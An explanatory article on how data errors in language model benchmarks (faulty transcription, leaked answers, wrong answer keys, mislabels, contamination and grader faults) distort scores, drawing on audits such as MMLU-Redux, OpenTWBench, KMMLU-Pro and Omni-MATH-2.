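# Data errors in language model benchmarks: faulty transcription, leaked answers, wrong labels and their effect on scores

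## What a benchmark score is computed from

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers give to an artificial intelligence model to measure what it can do. For language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, the result is usually a percentage. Developers publish it when they release a model, and other people use it to rank and choose models. The percentage depends on the model's ability, but also on the wording of the questions, the answers recorded as correct and the program that marks the responses, and mistakes occur in all three.

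Much of the research on such mistakes concerns MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects that Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). Students collected its 15,908 questions by hand from free online sources, including practice questions for the US medical licensing exam.

### The parts of a benchmark

A benchmark is made up of *items*. Each item is one question or task, with its options, images and other attached material. The *answer key* is the answer recorded as correct. Many items also have *category labels* for subject, difficulty, language or whether the question needs an image. Researchers can use these labels to report a score for chemistry alone, or to leave out questions that need an image when they test a text-only model. The *grader* compares each response with the answer key and records a mark. It is usually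 a short program, but sometimes a second language model or a person.

Terms differ between groups. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, uses "task" for an item and "evaluation harness" for the software that runs the tasks, records what the model did and adds up the marks.

*Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024), an audit of the test, describes an MMLU row as containing the question as a string of text, a list of four choices, and the answer key as a whole number from 0 to 3.

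### One question, from paper to mark

Hendrycks and colleagues print a short high school mathematics question that asks how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100. The options are (A) 75, (B) 76, (C) 22 and (D) 23. The key is B, because subtracting 25 from 100 gives 75 and including both ends adds one. Suppose the question began on a printed exam paper, with the answers on a separate sheet.

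The examiner can make the first mistake. National exam boards sometimes correct their errors, and benchmark builders have to check for these corrections. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* from fifteen years of Taiwan's national examinations and discarded 5,430 items that the authorities had voided.

Next, a program extracts the text from a scan or PDF. If it drops the three dots, the list becomes 25, 26, 100. That list has only three numbers, so none of the four options is still correct. The program might also mistake the 25 for the number of a new question. Huang and colleagues had to guard against this mistake because statute numbers and drug dosages inside their questions looked like question numbers.

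Then a person or a script pairs the question with its key. The Taiwanese answer sheets are grids, and a program reads the cells in a different order from the questions. If the pairing is off by one cell, every question gets its neighbour's answer. The overall statistics don't reveal this error, and Huang and colleagues caught it only by checking individual questions against what they knew of the subject. Even if B is paired correctly, it must still be converted to a number. In the MMLU format B becomes 1, because the count starts at 0, and a script that counts from 1 would read that 1 as A. The benchmark would then mark 75 as correct, which is the answer a person gets by forgetting to count both ends.

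The row also needs a subject label. If the item is wrongly labelled as elementary mathematics, its mark counts towards the wrong subject score, but the total over all items stays the same.

The harness then sends the question and options to the model. If the paper had a worked solution beneath the question and the extraction program included it, the model also receives the line "100 − 25 + 1 = 76" and only has to copy the answer.

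The final step is marking the answers. When Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, on MMLU, they compared the probabilities that the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D as the next piece of text, and took the highest as its answer. Many evaluations now let a model write freely, so the grader has to find the answer in the response. If a model writes "Counting both ends, there are 76", a grader that searches only for an option letter will mark the response wrong even though it is correct.

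### What accuracy measures

The usual score is *accuracy*, the share of responses that match the key:

accuracy = (number of responses that match the key) ÷ (number of items)

Accuracy measures agreement with the answer key, which is the same as correctness only where the key is right. When an item's key is wrong, a model loses the mark for answering correctly and gains it for making the same mistake as the key. On a test of 100 items, each with one correct option, if five of the keys are wrong, a model that answers every item correctly scores 95%, while a model that had memorised the answer key would score 100%.

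Wrong keys can shift accuracy by at most *w*, the share of items that have them, because only those items can be misgraded. If *C* is the share of items the model really answers correctly, its measured accuracy lies between *C* − *w* and *C* + *w*. Where it lies in that range depends on how the model answers the items with wrong keys, which cannot be determined from the score alone.

### Four errors in the data

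A *transcription error* is a difference between the source item and the benchmark item introduced by parsing, typing or converting an image to text. The lost dots are a minor example. A more serious one is the loss of a picture, table or passage needed to answer the question. Hong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *From KMMLU-Redux to Pro*, built a test from Korean professional licensing exams and tried to keep such items by having annotators replace images with equivalent text where possible. This step can itself introduce errors.

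A *wrong key* is an answer key that is incorrect for the item as published. Even a faithful copy of the examiner's key can still be wrong if the question was changed when it was copied into the benchmark file. Other wrong keys are copying errors in the key itself. Gema and colleagues mention MMLU items for which the answer is B in the source but C in the benchmark. They classify items with no correct option, or several correct options, separately from items whose key names the wrong option.

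*Answer leakage* occurs when the material given to the model with an item contains the answer or a strong clue to it. Hong and colleagues found questions that contained their own answers in KMMLU, an older Korean benchmark whose builders had collected exam questions from websites. These leaks raised KMMLU scores, while the other types of error the team studied lowered them.

A *wrong category label* places an item in a subject, difficulty, language or other group where it does not belong. In some datasets, the category is the answer a model must give, so the label is also the answer key. One example is RVL-CDIP, a collection of document images sorted into types such as letter, memo and invoice. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) reports that about 10.5% of the dataset's documents are wrongly labelled.

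These errors can overlap. A single dropped symbol is a transcription error, and it may leave the item with a wrong key as well.

### Contamination

A score can also mislead when every row of the file is correct, if the model's training data contains benchmark items or answers. This is called *contamination*, and it includes paraphrases and translations. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several ways it happens. A developer's web crawl may pick up the benchmark's own files, or blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the questions. Collections of example questions and answers used in later training may resemble the test. Somebody may also include the test on purpose to get a higher score.

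Contamination is easy to confuse with answer leakage because both can give a model an answer it did not work out. A leaked answer is part of the test item, so every model that takes the test receives it and a careful reader can spot it. Contamination happens during the training of a particular model, so it cannot be found by reading the item. Hong and colleagues therefore compared KMMLU with the Korean part of a large web corpus, looking for shared sequences of words, and flagged 1.88% of the data.

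A match of that kind shows that an item was available for training, but not how much training on it raised the score. To measure this directly, Singh (2026) wrote 2,048 new programming tasks for *LeakScale*, each with four possible values to choose from. The right choice in each task depended on an invented fact that no model could work out. Singh then trained two versions of each model, each on the facts for a different half of the tasks, so that for every task one version had seen the fact and the other had not. Versions that had not seen the fact scored about 25%, the rate expected from guessing. Versions that had seen it scored 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points higher, depending on the model and the programming language, and most of the gain remained when Singh reworded the tasks. The tasks were artificial and Singh repeated each training record 32 times, so these figures cannot be used to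 correct scores on other benchmarks. They do show that exposure in training can raise scores on items without errors.

### Grader faults

A *grader fault* occurs when the scoring program or judge model fails to recognise a correct response or accepts a wrong one. Hasan and Lwowski (2026), in *Same Outputs, Different Scores*, examined the graders of eight peer-reviewed benchmarks that combine images with text. They stored the responses of five open models and scored the same responses under different rules, so any change in the score had to come from the grading.

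In one of these benchmarks, MMAD, the model looks at an industrial part and has to answer yes or no to whether it is defective. One response was "The object is a nail," which doesn't answer the question. When MMAD's grader cannot find an option letter in a response, it picks the option whose spelling is closest to the response. Here it picked "Yes", which matched the key, so the response counted as correct.

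Over all 1,670 items, Pixtral-12B scored 65.6% under the closest-spelling rule and 44.4% when the grader marked unreadable responses wrong. Llama-3.2-11B scored 74.1% and 52.2% under the same two rules. The other three models gave clean option letters, so their scores did not change.

The strict rule also marks some correct answers wrong. Human readers went through 110 responses that lacked a clean letter, without seeing the key. The model had committed to an option in only 23% of them, yet the closest-spelling rule marked 72% correct. In 17% of the responses, the model had given the right answer in words, for example by writing "No.", and the strict rule marked all of those wrong. ScienceQA, a benchmark of science questions, has a similar problem. Its grader accepts the form "The answer is X.", but the models mostly wrote "The answer is (X)." When Hasan and Lwowski accepted both forms and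 marked the remaining unreadable responses wrong, Llama-3.2-11B's score rose from 44.8% to 74.3%.

All five models were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, and changing only the treatment of unreadable responses produced no robust change in their ranking. How the grader reads answers can still affect the scores of models that follow instructions better. Hasan and Lwowski also tested a model that reasons in writing before it answers and that always supplied a letter. Because its reasoning repeated the options, it scored 68.9% on MMAD when the grader took the first letter in the text and 78.4% when the grader took the last. MMAD's published code contains both versions of the grader.

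Text-only tests have the same weakness. Huang and colleagues saw one model's accuracy on a civics subject rise from 20.8% to 93.9% when they told it to put its final letter in a marked box and graded only that letter. The new instruction also changed the responses, so it may account for part of the gain. Grading errors affect the strongest models too. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published computational results, where the grader rejected "96.12" because the answer key had more decimal places. Anthropic reports a score of 95% after repairs to the grader, but the repairs also covered unclear tasks, and the model ran in less restrictive software.

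### Where the items come from

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 language model benchmarks from six leading research conferences and gives the broadest count of sources. It examines *construct validity*, the degree to which a score supports claims about the ability that the test is supposed to measure. Construct validity covers more than data errors, since a set of school arithmetic problems with a flawless answer key may still be poor evidence about logical reasoning in general.

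New items written by hand appear in 43.3% of the benchmarks reviewed, items from earlier benchmarks in 42.6%, items from human exams and other existing material in 38.2%, and items generated by language models in 31.2%. The shares add up to more than 100% because most benchmarks draw on more than one source. The figures are approximate because two reviewers coding the same paper agreed only moderately, and because the review leaves out tests that companies released without peer review. The review also found that 81.3% of benchmarks use exact matching for at least part of their marking, which leaves them open to the kind of fault that ScienceQA's grader has.

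A benchmark that reuses questions from an older one can inherit their errors. Gema and colleagues note that mistakes from MMLU persist in MMLU-Pro, a harder benchmark that other researchers built partly from MMLU. Items drafted by a language model also need checking against a source. For a second Taiwanese test, Huang and colleagues used a judge model to compare each drafted answer with its source passage, and 256 of 2,939 items failed.

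Exams have advantages, since professionals write the questions and an official key exists. But someone has to turn the exam papers into rows of data. Hong and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o to read official PDF files, then needed people to review the result because the model had difficulty with tables and blurred pages. Huang and colleagues rejected any exam paper that their software could not read with confidence. They started with 13,812 papers and threw out 2,002 because the extracted questions were incomplete.

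## Errors made when questions are digitised or converted from images

Exam boards usually publish their papers as PDF files. A PDF records which characters to draw and where on the page. It often does not record that a line of text is the second option of question 14, or that a diagram belongs to the question above it, so extraction software must infer this from the layout. Scanned papers are harder because each page is only a picture, and the software must first recognise the characters, a step called optical character recognition (OCR). Transcription errors can enter at either step, or later when people or programs clean, translate or reformat the text.

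### Lost and misread characters

Taiwan's national examinations mark their options with circled symbols. The PDF files store these markers as private characters, codes to which the Unicode text standard assigns no fixed meaning. When Huang and colleagues extracted the text, the markers came out as empty boxes. Without markers, a program cannot separate one option from the next. The team fixed this by mapping each private code to a letter from A to E.

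Cleaning up the text can cause similar errors. Programs often standardise text so that different forms of the same character match, and one common Unicode method replaces circled digits with plain ones. A question about ventilators in the Taiwanese exams has the option "only ②③⑥", meaning that statements 2, 3 and 6 are true. This method would change it to "only 236". Huang and colleagues used a different method that keeps such distinctions.

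*RoBiologyDataChoiceQA* (Ghinea, Corbeanu and Dumitran, 2025) collects about 14,000 Romanian biology questions from olympiad papers and university admission books. Extraction broke words in the olympiad PDFs into fragments. The admission books were scans whose Romanian text included Greek letters such as α and β. The OCR program Tesseract misread more characters when set to read both Romanian and Greek. Confusing α with β could turn a question about the pancreatic cells that release glucagon into one about those that release insulin.

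### Questions, options and answers that come apart

When text is extracted from Taiwan's official answer grids, the first answer in a row is often merged with the row's label. If a program discards the merged text as a label, it loses that answer and shifts every later answer in the row to the previous question. For example, if the correct answers begin B, D, A, C, the program records D for the first question, A for the second and C for the third. The shifted key has almost the same number of As, Bs, Cs and Ds as the real one, so statistics for the whole file look normal. But a model that answers every four-option question correctly matches the shifted key only by chance, about a quarter of the time. Huang and colleagues avoided this by matching answers to questions by their positions on the page, using column spacing taken from the grid itself.

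When a program mistakes a statute number for a question number, it cuts the question in two, leaving the first part without options and the second without a beginning. To prevent this, Huang and colleagues required question numbers to rise in order. Their software also compared the number of questions stated on the exam paper with the number it had found, and rejected the whole paper if they differed.

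Options can also go missing, and some questions make no sense without them. *CombiGraph-Vis* (2025), a benchmark of 1,135 problems from Iran's national informatics olympiad, includes a question about a calculating machine. The machine has one memory, which starts at zero. It can add a whole number or a variable to the memory, or multiply the memory by one. The question asks which of these the machine cannot calculate:

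1. ax² + bx + c
2. (a + b)xy + ya
3. (ax + by)(a + b)
4. 3x⁵ + 1
5. The machine can calculate all of them.

The answer is option 3, because the machine has nowhere to store *ax* while it calculates *by*. If extraction loses the list, nobody can answer the question.

Questions that share an introduction can lose it when they are digitised. One olympiad exam defines a "counting table" as a table of whole numbers in which neighbouring cells differ by exactly one, then asks three questions about such tables. A program that copies only the questions leaves the term undefined. CombiGraph-Vis therefore stores the shared text with each question that needs it. Huang and colleagues instead removed 2,876 items that continued a previous question.

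### Damaged mathematical notation

The calculating-machine question also shows how a small loss can change the correct answer. If extraction drops the brackets, option 3 becomes ax + bya + b, which the machine can calculate by starting with b, multiplying by y, adding x, multiplying by a and adding b. It can still calculate the others, so the correct answer becomes option 5, but the answer key still lists option 3.

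*CombiGraph-Vis* lists conversion errors such as a binomial coefficient, the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*, that became the fraction *n*/*k*. With *n* = 6 and *k* = 2, this changes the value from 15 to 3. It also lists dropped subscripts, which can make two different variables look the same. Superscripts disappear too. When Hong and colleagues used GPT-4o to search KMMLU for errors, they gave it "m2" in place of "m²" as an example of a notation error. GPT-4o flagged notation errors in 846 questions, or 2.42% of the test.

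A stray comma can corrupt an answer key. *ASyMOB* (Shalyt, Elimelech and Kaminer, 2026) describes an example from OlympiadBench, a collection of competition problems in mathematics and physics. The task is to solve log₂ *x* − 2 log₂ *y* = 2 for *y* in terms of *x*. The left side equals log₂(*x*/*y*²), so *x*/*y*² = 4 and *y* = ½√*x*. The dataset's full solution reaches this answer, but its answer field reads "½, √*x*". A rule-based grading program treats the comma as a separator between two answers and rejects the correct one.

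The right repair depends on where the error entered. A benchmark builder can correct a conversion error by returning to the source, unless the source itself is wrong. CombiGraph-Vis divides errors by origin into three types. Conversion errors come from the parser. Translation and annotation errors come from the people or programs that prepared the English version, for instance by swapping options B and C. Original source errors, such as a wrong constant, are already in the archived paper.

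To find these errors, the builders had language models check each problem for typos and mistranslations that changed its meaning, solutions that did not fit the problem, and mismatches between the solution and the answer key. They ran these checks three times and combined the reports by majority vote. The models exaggerated severity, and problems they rated as having major issues typically had only minor typos, so the builders sent every problem with any reported issue to a second stage.

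One model classified each error by its source. A second repaired the conversion errors but left the original Persian text unchanged, so the builders could still compare the two versions. A third rechecked each repair until it passed five times in a row, with a limit of 20 checks. People handled serious source errors and problems with interpreting images.

### Transcription by vision-language models

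Many benchmark builders now transcribe pages with vision-language models, which accept images as well as text and use context to interpret unclear characters. Ghinea and colleagues got better results on their scanned books from one such model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, than from Tesseract, although Gemini sometimes copied a question twice.

Context can also lead a model to change correctly transcribed text. Ghinea and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash and a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, to repair the broken words in the olympiad papers without changing their meaning. The models often "corrected" options that the examiners had made wrong on purpose. For example, if a wrong option says that the liver produces insulin and a model changes "liver" to "pancreas", the option becomes true, and the question may have two correct answers but an answer key that lists only one. The new option reads well, so a proofreader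 who does not look at the original has no reason to suspect it. The team reviewed the output by hand.

Models also fill in text that nobody can read. *MathDoc* (Zhou, Tuo and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 3,609 questions from photographed high school mathematics papers. Handwriting, stains and folds covered parts of the pages, and experts judged 673 of the questions unrecognisable. For those, the correct response was to refuse or leave a gap. For the legible questions, the paper scored each transcription from 0 to 1 for similarity to the printed text, based on the number of characters that would have to change to make them match.

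On multiple-choice questions, Qwen3-VL-30B copied most accurately, with a similarity of 0.85, but it refused only 14% of the unrecognisable questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.82 and refused 51%. GPT-4o scored 0.38 and refused 25%. When models did not refuse an unrecognisable question, they tended to copy fragments or invent the missing parts. Most models did worse on multiple-choice questions than on longer problems. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to tightly packed options, where a small positioning error puts text in the wrong place.

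These rates apply to very poor pages, because the team chose 460 difficult images from about 30,000. The reference copies also began as drafts by another Qwen model, and although experts corrected the drafts, this may have helped Qwen3-VL-30B. The results still warn benchmark builders that a model can copy legible text accurately but fail to report what it cannot read.

Newer models still make many transcription errors. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) tests 58 models released up to September 2026. Language models wrote the 1,475 test pages, such as invoices and medical records, as web pages, so the source code provides the correct text. Each page comes in three versions: clean, digitally degraded, and a real capture, such as a phone photograph of a printout. The score, out of 100, averages the accuracy of the text, formulas and tables.

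GLM-5.3-Flash had the highest average over the three versions, 79.69, and the mean for all models was 63.84. Scores averaged 3.34 points lower on degraded pages than on clean ones, and 11.61 points lower on real captures. TeleOCR, a specialised parser, led on clean pages with 87.16 but scored 69.08 on real captures, where Gemini 3.6 Flash led with 75.73.

A score of 80 measures similarity to the original, so it does not mean that one exam question in five would be wrong. Some differences are harmless, but others would ruin a question. For example, one model copied a table of environmental, social and governance ratings with all three scores but left out the label "Social" and its 25% weight.

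### How OpenTWBench filtered its exam papers

Huang and colleagues kept 11,621 of their 13,812 exam papers, or 84%. They rejected 2,002 with incomplete questions, 188 in which the software found no questions, and one that failed to download. Rejecting doubtful papers keeps errors out, but it can change what the benchmark covers, because papers with complicated layouts are more likely to be rejected.

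The accepted papers yielded 629,343 items, and filters then removed more than half of them:

| Reason for removal | Items |
|---|---:|
| Reprint of an item from another paper | 265,736 |
| Question in English | 70,386 |
| Not exactly four options | 14,779 |
| Depends on a figure | 6,113 |
| Voided by the exam authorities | 5,430 |
| More than one option to select | 3,513 |
| Already in TMMLU+, an older Taiwanese benchmark | 2,948 |
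| Continues a previous question | 2,876 |
| Correct option far longer than the others | 1,198 |
| Two identical options | 326 |
| Question text too short | 132 |
| Official keys that disagree between years | 27 |
| No question text | 25 |
| **Items published** | **255,854** |

Most of the removals were unrelated to transcription errors. Two early versions of the English-language filter also deleted 18,634 valid medical questions because the answer options contained English terms. Huang and colleagues corrected this by applying the filter only to the question text.

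The team used the reprinted questions to test the answer keys, since a question that appears in two exam papers should have the same official answer in both. The software grouped items that had the same question text and the same options, in any order, and found 31,312 groups. It then compared the words of the correct answers rather than their letters, because the exam board sometimes reorders the options, so "sine wave" may be C in one year and A in another. Huang and colleagues had first compared letters when they checked TMMLU+, and found 322 apparent conflicts. Only one remained after they compared the words.

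The keys agreed in 99.91% of the groups. The team examined all 27 exceptions by hand:

- Fourteen depended on figures. One question asks what instrument the picture shows. The 2013 key is a urinometer and the 2015 key is a refractometer, and both can be right because the pictures differ.
- Nine had the same answer with different spacing or punctuation.
- One had a new set of options, so the answer had changed with them.
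- One referred to a patient whose case description was elsewhere in the paper.
- Two were real contradictions. One asks what kind of signal a magnetic pulse sensor produces, and the official answer was a sine wave in 2013 and a square wave in 2014.

This is good evidence that the software paired questions and keys correctly, since a shifted answer grid would usually give a repeated question a different key from its other printings. It is weaker evidence that the keys are right, because the exam board can repeat a mistake and the check covers only questions that recur. The check also reveals a missing figure only if different printings used figures with different answers. If they used the same figure, the keys agree even though the item cannot be answered without it.

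### Missing figures

A figure-dependent item cannot be answered without a picture, table or passage. To find such items, Huang and colleagues searched for phrases that point to a figure. A looser search for the Chinese character for "figure" deleted library-science questions about classifying books, because the character is also part of the word for "books". The narrower search removed 6,113 items, and the team reported the problem as solved.

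After the first release, the team looked at subjects with low scores and found more items that relied on missing material. One item asks for the name of the muscle marked with an asterisk. Others describe a waveform or an ultrasound image in words and then ask what it shows. The team reviewed all 148 subjects again and withdrew 2,180 items from 97 of them. Of these items, 85.8% referred to figures, 7.0% continued earlier questions, and the rest lacked tables, passages or attachments. By this count, the original filter had caught only about three quarters of the items that needed a figure.

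This problem was hard to see in the total score because the withdrawn items are only 0.85% of the published set. A model that would answer 82% of them correctly with the figures, but has to guess without them, loses about half a percentage point from its total score. But the items were concentrated in subjects that rely on images, with 277 in dentistry, 166 in electronics and 142 in diagnostic radiology, so the effect on scores in those subjects could be much larger.

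A filter can delete good items or let bad ones through. Huang and colleagues conclude that benchmark builders who check only the deleted items will miss the bad items that reach the published test. The team noticed the library-science questions by looking through the deletions, but a bad item that gets through looks like every other item in the benchmark. To count these, the team had to review the published questions again. A small random sample would not have been enough, because at a rate of 0.85% a sample of 100 items has about a 43% chance of containing no bad items.

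In *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) reviewed by hand all 4,428 olympiad-level mathematics problems in the Omni-MATH benchmark. The team first repaired the LaTeX, the code that typesets the formulas. A mathematician then read every problem twice to check that it could be solved from the information given and that an automatic grader could mark it. Where a figure, an option or part of the question was missing, the team looked for the original, sometimes with help from GPT-5.1.

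Omni-MATH-2 is a revised dataset in which 647 problems, or 14.6%, were edited. Many edits only fixed stray symbols or formatting, so 14.6% is not the share of problems that were unanswerable. The revision also tagged 247 problems, or 5.6%, as unsuitable for marking against an exact answer. Of these, 61 depended on an image, 115 asked for a proof, 54 asked for an estimate and 25 were too defective to keep. Some had more than one tag.

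One of the image problems reads: "What is the perimeter of the figure shown if *x* = 3?" The answer key is 23, because the stored solution gives the sides as *x*, 6, 10 and *x* + 1, for a perimeter of 2*x* + 17. None of those side lengths appears in the question. GPT-5 replied that the figure was missing and asked for the diagram or the side lengths. Omni-Judge, the language model that graded Omni-MATH, compared this reply with 23 and marked it wrong.

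A model that invented a number would have scored zero, as would one that correctly reported the missing information, so the benchmark cannot distinguish between them. A model could earn the mark only by a lucky guess or by having seen the problem before. When Ballon and colleagues used a more capable judge, GPT-5 mini, it also marked replies about missing information as wrong, because it was asked to compare each reply with the answer key.

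Converting a contest into a dataset can also lose the original marking scheme. Some of the proof problems have an answer key such as "Yes, proven", and Omni-Judge marked a GPT-5 response wrong even though it contained a proof. On an estimation problem, GPT-5 gave an answer that would have earned 18.44 of 20 points under the contest's own rule, but Omni-Judge gave it no points.

Two full readings missed some errors. Ballon and colleagues later examined 100 cases in which the two judges disagreed about GPT-5's answers. In three of these, the problem was badly posed, and its ambiguity became clear only when someone tried to solve it. In another 11, the answer key was wrong or incomplete. The original review had not covered answer keys.

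### Replacing figures with words

Builders of a text-only test can keep questions that depend on figures by describing the figures in words. Hong and colleagues did this for KMMLU-Pro, their test of 2,822 questions from the exams for 14 Korean professional licences. They took four of the exams from earlier datasets. For the rest, 23 annotators corrected GPT-4o's transcriptions, rewrote tables in LaTeX and left out questions whose images they could not describe. They also discarded questions that allowed more than one answer.

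The work took eight business days and cost about $14,000. Hong and colleagues kept the cost down by employing annotators who were not subject experts, since the official answer keys needed no checking. Such annotators can check a garbled table against the PDF if they read carefully, but they may not know which details matter in an X-ray or a circuit diagram.

A Taiwanese exam question illustrates the difficulty of replacing an image with a written description. It shows an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, and asks for the diagnosis. In one year the correct answer was first-degree heart block, in which each signal from the upper chambers of the heart reaches the lower ones late. An annotator who writes "a regular trace with a series of peaks" makes the question unanswerable, while one who writes that every signal arrives late gives away the diagnosis. Even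 a good description changes what the question tests, because the model no longer has to find the delay in the trace.

Reading the images is often the hard part. On *CombiGraph-Vis*, where models receive the images, GPT-5 correctly answered 83.5% of the problems without images and 68.2% of those with them. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 80.8% and 66.9%. The two groups contain different problems, so image reading may not explain the whole gap. But a text-only version of such a benchmark would probably be easier, whether its builders described the images or left out the problems that have them.

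Omitting exam questions affects how to read claims that a model has passed a professional exam. For most of the licences in KMMLU-Pro, passing requires at least 40% in every subject and an average of 60%. Hong and colleagues apply these thresholds to the multiple-choice questions that remain, but acknowledge that this cannot fully reproduce exams that rely heavily on images. The benchmark also omits the later stages of some exams, which require written answers.

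### Which errors lower scores and which raise them

Most transcription errors lower scores, because they remove information that a model needs or leave the answer key pointing to the wrong option. In KMMLU, the errors that lowered scores were missing references, damaged notation and unclear wording. GPT-4o flagged 512 questions, or 1.46% of the test, for missing references, such as an absent table or image.

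Better models usually lose more marks. On a four-option multiple-choice exam with a shifted answer grid, the score of a model that answers every question correctly falls from 100% to about 25%, while a model that picks answers at random still scores about 25%. The error therefore lowers the average score and hides the difference between the two models.

Conversion errors can raise scores. A text description that replaces a figure may state what the model was meant to work out from it, and a parser may include the worked solution in the question. Errors can also make guessing easier. If two wrong options become identical, a model can rule out both, because only one option can be correct. On a four-option question, a random guess between the remaining two succeeds half the time.

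A question that cannot be answered from its text can also reward a model that has seen the original. One of the 25 problems that Ballon and colleagues marked for deletion asks for the smallest positive integer that does not appear in any problem statement at the HMMT November 2023 tournament. Working this out requires all the question sheets. GPT-5 did not have them, but it gave the correct answer and received the mark.

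## Wrong and ambiguous answer keys

A benchmark can reproduce an exam question perfectly and still mark the correct answer as wrong. The builder may have miscopied the answer, the source may have had it wrong, or the answer may have gone out of date. Some questions have more than one right answer, and others have none among their options. All of these problems lower a capable model's score, but they need different fixes.

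### Five ways a key can fail

One calculus problem asks how far prey dropped by a hawk travels before it hits the ground, if it falls along the curve *y* = 180 − *x*²/45. The correct answer is 209.1 metres, which is also the answer in the original source, a collection of university science problems called SciBench. MMLU-Pro converted the problem into a ten-option question whose key is option B, 198.7 metres, even though option F is 209.1 metres. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, traced the mistake to this conversion.

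Some answer keys were wrong from the start. In one problem from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, Sasha and Julie play basketball for opposing teams. Sasha scores 14 points in the first game, and Julie scores 4 fewer, which is 10. In the second game, Sasha scores 6 fewer than Julie did in the first, which is 4. Sasha's total is therefore 18, but the key is 14 because the reference solution contains a reasoning error.

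Other keys go out of date. MMLU includes questions about when the current Dalai Lama was born and how many states are likely to have nuclear weapons "right now". Gema and colleagues found an astronomy question that newer discoveries had left without a correct option. Including a date in the question prevents this, as in an MMLU question about what is true of informal carers "as of 2020".

A question can also have more than one right answer. In one MMLU logic question, (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C is marked correct in the key but F ∧ L ∧ ¬C is not, though both formulas mean that F and L are true and C is false.

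Finally, all the options can be wrong. In an MMLU psychology question, a parsing error turned the correct option, 0.12, into 0.42.

### Which items a new key can repair

Changing the key repairs a multiple-choice item only if exactly one option is right. The key for the hawk question should be F instead of B, and the key for the basketball question should be 18 instead of 14. An outdated key can be corrected the same way if the new answer is among the options, but someone will have to update it again unless the question also specifies a date.

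Both formulas in the logic question are correct, so switching the key from one to the other would only change which models are marked wrong. The benchmark's builder has to replace one of the formulas or program the grader to accept both. In the psychology question, none of the listed options is correct, so the builder has to restore the missing option or delete the question.

How to fix a wrong key also depends on the benchmark's format. In another GSM8K problem, Marin and Nancy each eat 4 apples a day, and the model must work out how many they eat in 30 days. The answer is 240, but the key is 150 because the reference solution counts only one apple a day for Nancy. Models answer GSM8K problems with a number, so correcting the key is enough. GSM-MC, a multiple-choice version of GSM8K made by other researchers, doesn't have 240 among its options, so it needs a new option as well as a new key.

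### How MMLU-Redux classifies errors

To find out how common such errors are in MMLU, Gema and colleagues drew 100 random questions from each of the 57 subjects. Fourteen experts on the research team checked the 5,700 questions by hand. The resulting dataset, MMLU-Redux, keeps the original questions, options and keys and labels any errors by type, so users can decide which items to drop.

The experts went through each item in a fixed order:

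1. Is the question clear, and does it contain enough information?
2. Are the options clear and distinct?
3. Is exactly one option correct, or are there several or none?
4. If exactly one is correct, does it match the key?

Each item received only the label for the first check it failed, so an unclear question with a wrong key counts as unclear.

To judge an answer, the experts first searched the web for the exact question and options. If they found the source, they checked its answer but could overrule it. Otherwise they looked for evidence from sources such as textbooks, government websites and the World Health Organization. They could mark a question as needing more expertise than they had, and they could record the source, a better answer and the likely cause of the error.

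The table gives the estimated percentage of MMLU's 14,042 test questions with each type of error, and the number found in the virology sample, which had the most errors.

| Error type | Share of MMLU | Virology sample of 100 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unclear question | 2.47% | 14 |
| Unclear options | 0.44% | 2 |
| No correct option | 0.62% | 4 |
| Several correct options | 1.54% | 4 |
| Wrong key | 1.42% | 33 |
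| **All errors** | **6.49%** | **57** |

Correcting the wrong keys would fix only about a fifth of the estimated errors in MMLU, but more than half of those in virology. One faulty item gives sending the American army to West Africa as the way to prevent outbreaks of Ebola. Most of the virology questions come from the student resources for a textbook, *Human Virology*, and many of the wrong keys belong to easy questions, such as choosing the description of a pandemic. Gema and colleagues therefore suspect that a program misread the source.

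The overall estimate of 6.49% weights each subject by its number of questions. Virology has only 166 test questions and contributes about 0.7 percentage points. Professional law has 1,534 questions and an error rate of 18% in its sample, so it contributes about 2 points, almost a third of the total. That sample had only 100 questions, so sampling error alone could put the true rate in professional law anywhere from about 12% to 27%, which would move the overall estimate by up to a percentage point.

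Eleven of the 18 faulty law questions had several correct options. The questions assume US law without clearly stating the jurisdiction, and many legal principles are open to interpretation.

### Cutting five options to four

Every MMLU question has four options, but some come from sources that use five, such as practice papers for the GRE, a US graduate admissions test. The person converting such a question has to delete an option and may delete the correct one. If they always delete option E, and the correct answers are spread evenly over the five letters, one question in five loses its correct answer.

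The key still marks one of the four remaining options as correct, although all four are wrong, so the data file does not show that any option was lost.

Gema and colleagues found college chemistry questions that had lost their correct answer, option E, when five options were cut to four. They labelled two of the 100 chemistry questions they checked as having no correct option. This loss is avoidable, since most of the college mathematics questions also come from five-option GRE papers, and the team found only one bad conversion among the 100 it checked. Even a careful cut makes a question slightly easier, because it raises the chance of guessing correctly from 20% to 25%.

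### The dispute over Humanity's Last Exam

Many MMLU errors are easy to confirm because the questions are simple or their sources are available. Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, is much harder to check. Specialists wrote its questions to be difficult for the best models, and few people can judge the answers without research.

FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents to search the scientific literature, tested its system on the chemistry and biology questions and noticed answer keys that looked wrong. Experts in both subjects then compared the keys and the written reasoning behind them with published research, with help from the company's own research tools. In 2025 FutureHouse reported that peer-reviewed evidence directly conflicted with the answers to 29% (±3.7 percentage points) of the text-only questions in these subjects.

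One of the disputed questions asks how long a single-dose ampoule of medicine remains usable after being punctured in a sterile environment. The answer key gives one hour, and its rationale cites the US standard for preparing medicines. FutureHouse read the one-hour limit as applying to vials but not to ampoules, and an independent expert agreed that the correct answer is to use an ampoule immediately. FutureHouse also found a presentation slide that could have misled the question's author.

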